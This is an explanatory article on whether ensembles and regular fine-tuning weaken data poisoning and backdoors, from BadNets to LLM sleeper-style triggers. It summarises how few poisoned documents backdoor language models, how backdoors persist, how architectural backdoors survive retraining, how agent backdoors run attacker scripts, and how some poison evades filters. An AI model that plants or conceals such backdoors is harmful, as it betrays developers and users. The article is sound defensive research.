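# Whether ensembles and regular updates reduce the effect of poisoned or backdoored models

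## What are poisoning and backdoors, and why might ensembles or updates weaken them?

Developers train a machine-learning model on examples that pair inputs with the answers they want. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) until its outputs come close to those answers, so anyone who can change the examples can change the model. Poisoning means corrupting a model by inserting or altering examples in its training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers can plant backdoors by poisoning or by other means, and plenty of poisoning plants no backdoor.

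Two common practices might limit the damage from a corrupted model, though developers adopt them for other reasons. Developers combine several models into an ensemble, usually to improve accuracy, and take, for example, the majority vote of the models' answers as the output. They also update their models to keep up with new data or add abilities. How much either practice helps depends on how the model was corrupted and what the updates involve.

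*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a classifier of American street signs that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a special sticker on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains such a classifier on 10,000 photographs, and that 100 of them come from an attacker. Each of these shows a stop sign with a yellow square stuck to it and is labelled "speed limit". The poison ratio, the fraction of the training data that the attacker has poisoned, is 1%. Training only reduces errors, and in these data a yellow square always goes with the label "speed limit", so the classifier learns to give the square more weight than the red octagon.

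The company now tests its model on ordinary photographs, and the model gets 96% of them right. This figure is its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it looks normal. A tester who knew about the yellow square could add it to 200 new pictures of stop signs and count how many the model classifies as speed limits. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, so if the count is 190, the ASR is 95%.

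A defence has to lower the attack success rate (ASR) while keeping accuracy on clean inputs high. Either number alone is little evidence that a defence works, since a model that answers at random also has a low ASR.

Some poisoning attacks work without a trigger. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker sends spam containing many words from legitimate email. The filter trains on these messages, learns to associate the words with spam, and starts to block real correspondence. The attacker does not alter any emails after training. Such attacks can be untargeted, lowering accuracy on a wide range of inputs, or can target a single case, such as how a speech recogniser classifies one digit spoken by one person. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, has to act twice, first by altering the training data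 or the model and then by adding the trigger to an input.

Terminology varies. *Development-time threats*, part of a free AI security guide from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, uses the term sabotage for general damage and treats "targeted" poisoning as a synonym for a backdoor. OWASP separates them because sabotage is easier to detect. It shows up on regular inputs, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching it. A backdoor doesn't show up on those inputs, and reading the model's parameters doesn't help because they make no sense to humans.

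### Where the corruption enters

OWASP classifies attacks by whether the attacker gets in through the training data, the developer's engineering environment, or a supplier of finished models. For judging ensembles and updates, it is more useful to classify attacks by whether the attacker changed the training data, the weights, or the architecture and code.

Training data are the most exposed because developers collect so much from strangers. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. Some leave corrupted material on the web and wait for a harvesting program to collect it, while others can send samples straight to whoever is compiling the data, as users of a chatbot or spam filter can. OWASP points out that some image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than pictures, so the content at an address can change after the list is published. A developer exposed to these attacks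 still controls the training, and can filter the data, divide them among several models, or discard the model and start again.

Someone who downloads a finished model has fewer options. Most users of language models adapt a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on a very large body of text. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) name two openings that attackers commonly exploit in this setting: poisoned public datasets and backdoored pre-trained models. An attacker may backdoor a model by poisoning its training data or by editing its parameters directly, in which case there are no poisoned examples to find. Users who never had the training data cannot divide or clean it, but they can train the model further or compare it with models from other suppliers.

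The third opening is the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections that the parameters fill, and the code that comes with the model. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques and of mitigations against them. According to the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a poisoned model on a public repository may contain manipulated configurations, architecture or code as well as manipulated weights. Retraining the same architecture changes the parameters but doesn't remove a backdoor in the architecture itself.

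MITRE also records a cruder attack, in which model files on Hugging Face, a public model repository, gave an attacker control of the user's computer as soon as the user loaded them. The security firm ReversingLabs found the files in 2025. Neither voting nor updating prevents this kind of attack, and an ensemble of downloaded models slightly increases the risk because the user has more files to load.

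### Why an ensemble or an update might help

Goldblum and colleagues write targeted poisoning as two problems, one inside the other. Call the clean data C and the poison P. On the inside, the developer's training finds the parameters θ′ that minimise the loss, a measure of error, on C and P together. On the outside, the attacker chooses P so that a model with parameters θ′ gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, y, on the target input, x:

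choose P to minimise L(F(x, θ′), y), where θ′ = the θ that minimises the loss on C ∪ P

Here F(x, θ′) is the model's output and L is again the loss, which now measures the distance from the attacker's answer. The attacker has to guess how somebody else will train the model. An ensemble combines the model's answer with those of other models before the user sees a result, and an update moves the parameters away from θ′. Either may make the attack fail, unless the attacker anticipated it.

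An ensemble can outvote a backdoored model. Suppose the company with the traffic signs runs three classifiers, and only one has learned the yellow square. When a stop sign has the square on it, that classifier outputs "speed limit" but the other two output "stop", so the majority is right and the car brakes. The method's great attraction is that nobody needs to know that there is a backdoor, which model has it, or what the trigger looks like. But it works only while most members are free of the backdoor, and three models trained on the same 10,000 photographs may well all have it. One way to limit how many members are exposed to the poisoned data is a partitioned ensemble, whose members train on separate parts of the training data.

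Updates may weaken a backdoor by causing the model to forget it. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so when training changes them to suit new data, older skills can decay. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is normally a problem, but here it would help. If the new data are clean, they don't reinforce the association between the yellow square and the speed limit, so that association may fade. Zhou and colleagues note that backdoors inserted by simple training on poisoned data can be easy to erase in this way.

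Further training may not remove a backdoor, though. Training changes parameters to reduce errors on the data at hand, and a backdoor causes no errors on clean photographs, because none of them has a yellow square. Training on clean data therefore doesn't directly counteract the backdoor, and if the backdoor fades, it does so as a side effect of other changes. General sabotage does cause errors on ordinary inputs, so correct examples of those inputs produce a large loss, and training tends to repair the damage.

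### What counts as updating

People use "updating" and "retraining" loosely, which hides differences that matter for backdoors. For example, OWASP describes fine-tuning as "retraining a model on a clean dataset", which a reader could easily take to mean training from scratch.

To retrain from scratch, the developer discards the old parameters and trains a new model from random ones. This removes whatever was wrong with the old weights, but if the poisoned photographs are still in the dataset, the new model learns from them just as the old one did. Retraining is also expensive, and it is usually not an option for users of a large pre-trained model, who downloaded it to avoid that expense.

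Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, starting from its current parameters. If a company fine-tunes its image classifier on each month's new photographs, each version starts from the previous version's parameters. Here, an update means fine-tuning a deployed model. Retraining from scratch, which starts from random parameters, is not an update. Nor is changing the instructions a language model receives with each request or the documents it can look up. Those changes can alter what the model does, but they leave its parameters, and any backdoor in them, unchanged.

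After pre-training, developers train language models in further stages, which they repeat when they revise a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use both methods to make models helpful and to stop them from producing harmful text. Both change the model's parameters, so either might disturb a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards fixed texts, whereas reinforcement learning only acts on what the model already tends to write. If nothing triggers the backdoor during reinforcement learning, the model never produces the backdoored answers that would receive low scores.

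A backdoor's persistence is the degree to which it still works after later training on clean data. Purification is training or editing a model to remove a backdoor. A monthly update is done for other reasons, so any effect it has on a backdoor is incidental.

### What current guidance recommends

In the ATLAS entry "Predictive AI Ensembles", MITRE advises developers to combine models that differ in architecture, training procedure or input features, in a way that keeps one fooled model from deciding the result. But the advice is meant for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool an uncompromised model. It does not automatically apply to poisoning, since models of very different design can all learn the same backdoor trigger, such as a sticker, from the same poisoned photographs.

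MITRE also links each mitigation to the attacks it should counter. It links ensembles to attacks that include compromised software and compromised models from the supply chain, reasoning that a flaw in one model or model family then reduces the ensemble's performance only slightly. It does not link them to the poisoning of training data, for which its recommendations include filtering the data, controlling access to it, and testing the finished model for signs of poisoning. The entry on ensembles lists no references, so readers cannot use it to find evidence of how well they work.

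ATLAS's advice on updating is more cautious than the common advice to keep models fresh. MITRE recommends that developers of generative models systematically retrain or fine-tune them to correct observed failures and reflect new policies. It gives this advice as part of alignment, the training that steers a model towards intended values and goals, and does not present it as a way to remove backdoors. It also warns that fine-tuning can remove alignment that a model learned earlier. An update that makes a model forget a backdoor may therefore also make it forget its safeguards.

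OWASP recommends ensembles specifically against poisoning. It suggests splitting the training set at random, training a model on each part, and ignoring a model whose output deviates from the rest, because the deviation may be a sign of manipulation. OWASP adds that this method, a partitioned ensemble, becomes less effective as the number of poisoned samples grows, but it does not say by how much and cites no study for the claim. On the same page, it also lists bagging, in which each model trains on a different subset of the data, and cites a 2021 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

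OWASP lists ensembles among the controls still available to someone who has obtained a trained model from a supplier, but the method starts with splitting the training set, which that person does not have. They would instead need several models from different sources, and would have to trust that the sources had not used the same poisoned data.

OWASP offers two controls for weakening poison through training. The first is to add clean data before or during training to outnumber the poisoned samples, though OWASP warns that the model may also lose some benign knowledge, especially of unusual cases. The second applies once a model exists, and consists of fine-tuning it on clean data, pruning it (removing neurons that it does not need for ordinary accuracy), or both. For this second control, OWASP cites research on fine-pruning, which combines the two, and on Selective Amnesia. Selective Amnesia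 first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets its proper task along with the backdoor, and then reteaches the task from a small set of correct examples. An owner applies these purification methods deliberately to a model that may be corrupt, and they are much more drastic than a routine update with last month's data.

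## Does more clean data, or retraining from scratch, remove the poison?

OWASP advises outnumbering poisoned samples with clean ones, assuming that an attack's success depends on the proportion of training data that is poisoned. If it did, large language models would be hard to poison, because developers train larger models on more text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would have to plant 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

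Simple backdoors need far less than that, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

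The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's writing (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

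With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

When Souly and colleagues held model size fixed and varied the amount of clean text fourfold, the poison's effect still changed little. They needed this test because model size and clean data grew together in the main comparison. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have masked a real effect of dilution.

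Fine-tuning gave the same result over a wider range of dataset sizes. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switches its answers from English to German. The ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered much more. The ASR passed 80% with 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and with 90 at the lowest.

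The traffic-sign example shows why this might happen. If the company adds 90,000 clean photographs to its original 10,000, the poison ratio drops from 1% to 0.1%. But the classifier still learns about yellow squares only from the 100 poisoned photographs, which all teach it the same thing. The new photographs would help only if some of them showed yellow squares with correct labels.

Similar results hold for agents, which are language models that can call software tools. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even where those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The clean data varied only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence against dilution than Souly and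 colleagues' fine-tuning runs, which covered a hundredfold range. In these *SilentCall* runs, clean data could also help the attacker, because without enough of it the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which exposed the backdoor.

### Where the share of poison does matter

Some poison has no trigger and spreads a faint signal over many examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a chosen target, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They deleted every answer that hinted at the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models named the target as their favourite far more often than before.

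Dilution worked in this case. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A plausible reason is that clean answers to ordinary requests directly counteract a slant in the poisoned answers, but don't directly counteract a backdoor. However, Draganov and colleagues haven't identified what carries the signal, and they tested only two dataset sizes.

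It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the script in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts in which a certain kind of file path served as the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the figure was 0% at all three sizes.

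Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for a different trigger, a rare string of characters. At 4 billion parameters, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the same text reduced the ASR from 20.0% to 0.8%. The cut lowered both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text, so this comparison can't show whether dilution caused the drop. Three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents each, in training sets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, are more informative. Their ASRs were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The ASR neither stayed steady, as one would expect if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, nor followed their share, but each figure comes from a single run. Since the team measured all of this after the clean training, a low ASR could also mean that the model learned the backdoor and then lost it.

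### Clean data after the poison

Souly and colleagues found that later training on clean data weakens a backdoor. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training with poison mixed in until a trigger made it switch to German almost every time. They then trained it only on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell.

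How fast the attack success rate (ASR) fell depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison. They varied how often a batch (the group of examples processed in one step) contained poison, and how much of each poisoned batch was poison. The three mixtures they followed all started with an ASR near 100%, but one that fell faster than another at first had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. They declined to draw a rule from only three curves.

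In another run, they added five wholly poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and then finished the schedule with clean data. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took longer. At first the model also switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. These mistakes might have led a tester to the backdoor, but the clean training soon removed them, well before it removed the backdoor.

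The clearest comparison comes from fine-tuning Llama. Training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, but shuffling a similar amount of clean data together with the poisoned examples made little difference.

Part of the explanation is probably that shuffling spreads the poisoned documents throughout training. If 250 of them sit at random positions in a training set, the clean text after the last one averages only 1/251 of the whole, or 0.4%. The model may forget a little between poisoned documents, but each new one renews the association. Adding clean data makes the gaps longer without changing this pattern, and forgetting seems to be slow enough for the backdoor to last through them. Once the poisoned documents stop for good, nothing renews the association and the small losses add up.

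Souly and colleagues offer a related hypothesis that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. In their experiments, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. This fits the hypothesis, because the same number of samples was then spread over fewer steps.

Clean data that comes before the poison has a less consistent effect. In the Llama experiments, 20 poisoned examples were too few to plant a backdoor after a long run of clean fine-tuning, and the attacker needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean ones than after 1,000. The researchers couldn't explain this. They saw no such protection in pretraining, where copies of Pythia that had completed 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean steps all learned the backdoor within about four poisoned batches.

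The result for clean data after the poison is encouraging for someone who updates a deployed model, provided that the new data really are clean. Erasing the Llama backdoor took a lot of data, but far fewer examples may be enough if they contradict the backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these were enough to bring the ASR below 30%. The comparison is rough because the models and backdoors differ. A defender also has to guess what the backdoor does before writing such examples.

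Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors, mostly ones that make a model produce gibberish, switch language or comply with harmful requests. They also acknowledge that they did not put their pretrained models through the realistic safety training that a commercial developer would use.

### Retraining on the same data or on filtered data

Retraining from scratch on the same poisoned data amounts to repeating the training with another seed. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment, 250 poisoned documents worked reliably across seeds, so the retrained model would probably be backdoored too. The seed matters more when the attack is weaker. In the *SilentCall* runs close to the threshold, it determined whether the backdoor took hold, and the training loss didn't show whether it had. Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter agents had attack success rates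 between 24.4% and 83.5% with the same kind and amount of poison. A developer who retrains on such data might get a less dangerous model, but couldn't tell without knowing the trigger.

Filtering the data before training has an advantage over dilution because it lowers the number of poisoned examples as well as their share. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. To get down to that number, a filter would have to find 60% of the poison if an attacker planted 250 documents, and 96% if the attacker planted 2,500. A cautious attacker can always plant more than the minimum, and Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all of the poison.

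Most filters look for examples that seem out of place. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a common approach is to run the training images through a network and inspect its internal representations, the numbers its layers compute for each image. Poisoned images often stand out in these representations even if they look normal to a person. Another method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, starts training on the suspect data and finds the examples that reach a low loss unusually early, since networks tend to learn a simple trigger faster than the real task. It then trains the model to unlearn those examples.

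Such methods can work very well. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) presents HARVEY, which removes poisoned samples without a reference set known to be clean. It brought the ASR below 2% in the worst case across a range of attacks, datasets and architectures, and preserved accuracy on ordinary inputs. However, the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most training-time defences are largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal, including "clean-label" poison, whose labels are correct. The work it cites for this dates from 2021 and 2022, so it doesn't count against HARVEY.

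*Phantom Transfer* describes a poison that is harder to filter out. Draganov and colleagues first tested their filters on a standard backdoor whose trigger was the word "BadMagick". A word-frequency filter and a language model acting as judge both caught every sample with the trigger. Neither kind of filter caught more than 6% of their own poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the remaining data. The model named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of answers after a random 10% of the data had been deleted as a control, 66% after the informed judge had filtered the data, and 44% after another model had paraphrased every example.

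These datasets consisted entirely of poison, so a filter had to find nearly all of it to make a difference, and a real attacker would rarely control that much. However, a version of the attack with a trigger used a half-clean dataset and survived the same filtering and paraphrasing. The version without a trigger was the one that dilution weakened, so extra clean data may help somewhat where filters fail.

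### Retraining the same architecture

A developer who discards the weights and the data may still keep the attacker's architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor that survives retraining from scratch on new data. They started with AlexNet, an image classifier. Normally an image passes through the layers in order, and each layer's parameters transform it. They added a direct connection from the original image to a pooling layer near the end, which summarises the output of earlier layers. They then gave that layer a fixed formula for detecting a small black-and-white checkerboard.

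The formula starts from a function of each pixel's brightness x, which runs from −1 for black to 1 for white:

f(x) = (e^x − 1)^10

A white pixel gives about 224, a mid-grey one gives 0 and a black one about 0.01. (These are the settings for a simpler version of the detector.) The layer computes f for the image and for its negative, averages each over patches of 3 by 3 pixels, and multiplies the results:

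A = average of f(x) × average of f(−x)

The product is large only if a patch contains both white and black. With these settings, an all-white patch gives about 2 and a checkerboard gives more than 12,000. The layer adds A to its normal output. For most images this changes very little, but a checkerboard makes A dominate the input to the later layers, and the classifier's answer becomes useless.

New weights don't remove the detector, because its formula has no trainable parameters. The later layers could in principle learn to cancel its effect, but only if it activated during training, and the checkerboard that triggers it almost never appears in clean photographs. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that when a detector raises false alarms in training, the network can learn to subtract its effect. They also ran an automated search for backdoored architectures. The ones it found had only weak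 effects, and nearly all of them lost the backdoor within a few epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning.

They compared their architectural backdoor with two attacks that act on the weights, the data poisoning from *BadNets* and a "handcrafted" backdoor, which an attacker inserts by directly editing the parameters of a trained network. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker supplied a classifier of German traffic signs and the user trained it further on about 3,000 photographs of Belgian ones. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, the handcrafted one was gone after a single epoch, and the architectural one stayed throughout.

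For the retraining test, they backdoored classifiers of everyday objects and animals, replaced all their weights with random ones, and trained the networks to recognise 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times for each attack. The two weight-based backdoors disappeared completely, and the trigger affected those models no more than it affected a model that had never had a backdoor. With the third backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of random guessing. One of these models identified every face with a checkerboard in the corner as Will Smith.

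In this version of the attack, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives because they don't know the new weights. The attack also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images. It needs a path from the input to the late layers with no trainable parameters, which a careful developer can look for and reject. Bober-Irizar and colleagues warn that such a path is harder to spot in architectures designed by automated search, which are often so irregular that an extra connection wouldn't stand out.

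The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists later variants of the attack that enter through a compiler (the software that translates a model for particular hardware) or through automated design tools. It notes that mainstream benchmarks lack detailed labels for structural backdoors, so it is hard to measure whether a repair is complete.

Backdoors can also be designed to steal data, as well as to change a model's answers. Servers often process requests from several users together in one batch to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents architectures that leak one user's data to another in the same batch, or let an attacker control the responses other users receive. It also proposes a defence with formal guarantees against this kind of attack, whereas earlier work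 relied on language models to find the malicious components.

Training code can carry a backdoor too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) describes the "blind" backdoor, in which an attacker alters the code that computes the loss without needing access to the training data. A codebase may contain many loss functions, so a reviewer can easily miss the change. Retraining from scratch on clean data with the same code can plant the backdoor again.

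## When can several models outvote a poisoned one?

A developer who can't be sure of removing a backdoor can try to outvote it. In majority voting, every model in an ensemble answers the same input separately, and the system outputs the answer that more than half of them gave. If no answer has a majority, the system needs another rule, such as choosing the most common answer or giving no answer.

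Voting works only while most of the models are free of the backdoor, and in practice it needs more than a bare majority of clean models, because they make mistakes too. If the company with the traffic signs runs five classifiers and two have learned to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit, the attacker wins the vote whenever one of the three clean classifiers makes the same mistake.

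A trigger changes the votes of only those members that have the matching backdoor. If two attackers use different triggers and each corrupts two of the five classifiers, four members are corrupt, but each trigger still produces only two wrong votes.

### Why independence matters

Suppose each of the five classifiers has a 20% chance of carrying a certain backdoor, and these chances are independent. The attacker needs at least three. There are ten ways to choose three classifiers from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the probability of a backdoored majority is

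10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. With fifteen independent classifiers it drops to 0.4%. Voting can also make things worse. If each member had a 60% chance of carrying the backdoor, a majority of the five would carry it 68% of the time.

Now suppose the five classifiers are fine-tuned copies of one downloaded model, and the only danger is that somebody backdoored that model. Either all five have the backdoor or none has, so the risk stays at 20%, the same as with one model.

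Most real ensembles fall in between. Suppose a shared source has a 10% chance of infecting all five members, and otherwise each member has an 11% chance of picking up the backdoor separately. Each member's total risk is still 20%, but a majority carries the backdoor about 11% of the time. Adding more members can't bring this below 10%.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar floor exists for ordinary errors. In its model, each member has accuracy α, and its errors depend on a hidden, normally distributed score that correlates with the other members' scores to a degree ρ. As the ensemble grows, the error rate of the majority approaches

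Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If each member errs 20% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the floor is about 12%.

Models in an ensemble can share a backdoor if they have the same training data, base model, supplier, or training code. Shared data may be the hardest to avoid, because developers of language models collect text from many of the same websites. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. The same documents might backdoor several companies' models if all the companies collect them and none filters them out.

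### How independent are language models?

Nobody knows which models have a backdoor, so it is hard to measure how often models from different suppliers share one. Ordinary mistakes are easier to count, and different language models make many of the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A developer who picks the five best models is therefore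 picking models that tend to make the same mistakes.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In this study, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on how much such overlap costs. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another (whether it follows, for example) on 1,000 items, and the correct label for each item was the majority view of 100 people. If k models' errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the ensemble is worth about

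k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, hardly more than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% or so that Kohli calculated for independent voters. Hard items accounted for little of the gap, at least when the measure of difficulty was how much the people had disagreed.

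Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

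By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when committees combined different kinds of models, the models' errors were weakly enough correlated for voting to help in practice, mainly in classification tasks.

These findings on accuracy don't show whether voting helps against a backdoor. An ensemble that is no more accurate than its best member may still be worth having, because the best member could be the backdoored one and the user can't tell. A correlation between ordinary errors also doesn't show how likely two models are to share a backdoor. Two models may fail the same hard question without having any poisoned data in common, and two models that rarely make the same mistakes might both have learned one trigger from the same 250 documents. The measurements are better read as a sign that models from different companies have more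 in common than users might expect.

A partial remedy is to count suppliers instead of models. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, notes that a large family of near-identical models may count as only about one independent vote, although simple voting gives each model its own. It proposes that each family vote internally and then cast a single vote. If five of an ensemble's nine models come from one supplier, a backdoor shared by those five decides the outcome under simple voting. If the other four come from four different suppliers, family voting gives the backdoored models only one vote in five.

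### Keeping the poison away from most members

A developer who trains the members of an ensemble can control the data used to train each one. The oldest method is bagging, which trains each member on its own random sample of the training set. Biggio, Corona and colleagues proposed bagging as a defence in 2011, arguing that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and tried it on a spam filter and a system that detects attacks on web servers.

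Ordinary bagging is a weak defence against a backdoor that needs few examples. It draws each sample with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once, and usually makes the sample as large as the original dataset. If 100 of the company's 10,000 photographs are poisoned, each member's sample contains about 63 different poisoned photographs, some of them several times, so every member is likely to learn the yellow square. With samples of only 50 photographs, about 60% of the members would see no poison at all, but a classifier trained on 50 photographs will not be very accurate. Defences that come with proofs accept less accurate members so that fewer of them are poisoned. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) note in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* that some of these defences use more than 1,000 members.

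Sometimes the data are already divided among several owners, so poison from one owner can be confined to one model. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, consider organisations that want to build a model together without showing each other their data. They can use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique in which several servers compute on data that none of them can read. The usual approach is to train a single model on everybody's data, but then one owner's poisoned data can corrupt it, and the servers can't easily look for the poison. In SafeNet, each owner trains a separate model and passes it to the servers in a form they can't read. The servers discard any model that does badly on a pooled set of test examples and take a majority vote of the rest.

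In one experiment, 20 owners trained simple classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Each poisoned owner added 100 examples that trained the classifier to label a 1 as a 7 if the top left pixel was white. A joint model trained on all the owners' data had an ASR of 100% with only one poisoned owner. SafeNet had an ASR of 0% with up to nine, and clean accuracy was about 99% for both. In a similar test with neural networks that classified pictures of clothing, one of the ten owners was poisoned. The ASR was 100% for the joint model and 0% for SafeNet, and both had a clean accuracy of about 84%.

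Chaudhari and colleagues also work out how many poisoned owners such a vote can tolerate. Suppose t of the m owners are poisoned, and each clean model errs at a rate of at most p. On average at least (m − t)(1 − p) models are then right, and this has to exceed m/2, so t must be below

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

With 20 owners, the vote can tolerate nine poisoned models if p is 2%, eight if it is 10%, and five if it is 30%. The proof that the ensemble is right with high probability within these limits assumes that clean models make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for inputs that are hard for all of them.

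Such inputs were a weak point in the experiments too. In one attack without a trigger, a single poisoned owner relabelled pictures that an ordinary model classified with low confidence. The attack succeeded against SafeNet on 21% of these pictures in the digit task and 32% in the clothing task, compared with 94% and 100% under joint training. SafeNet's clean models were often unsure about these pictures and didn't form a solid majority.

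Each model in SafeNet is trained on less data, which can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ensemble was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for a single owner's model and 65% for one model trained on all the data. Voting also takes longer because every model has to process the input. A prediction in the clothing task took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5. Owners can avoid most of this delay by starting from the same pre-trained model and retraining only its last layer, since the servers then run the shared layers only once. But SafeNet's guarantees then hold only if nobody has tampered with the pre-trained model, because every owner's model depends on it. SafeNet also can't help if an attacker publishes poisoned images that most of the owners collect.

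If the data arrive as a single dataset, the developer has to decide which examples each member of the ensemble gets. Most defences distribute them at random or by a hash function, a fixed formula whose output is unrelated to an example's risk. This tends to spread the poisoned examples evenly across the members. Bena and colleagues, at the University of Milan and Khalifa University, tried sending all suspicious examples to a single member, which the others can outvote. They scored each example on three signs of risk, such as lying far from other examples of its class.

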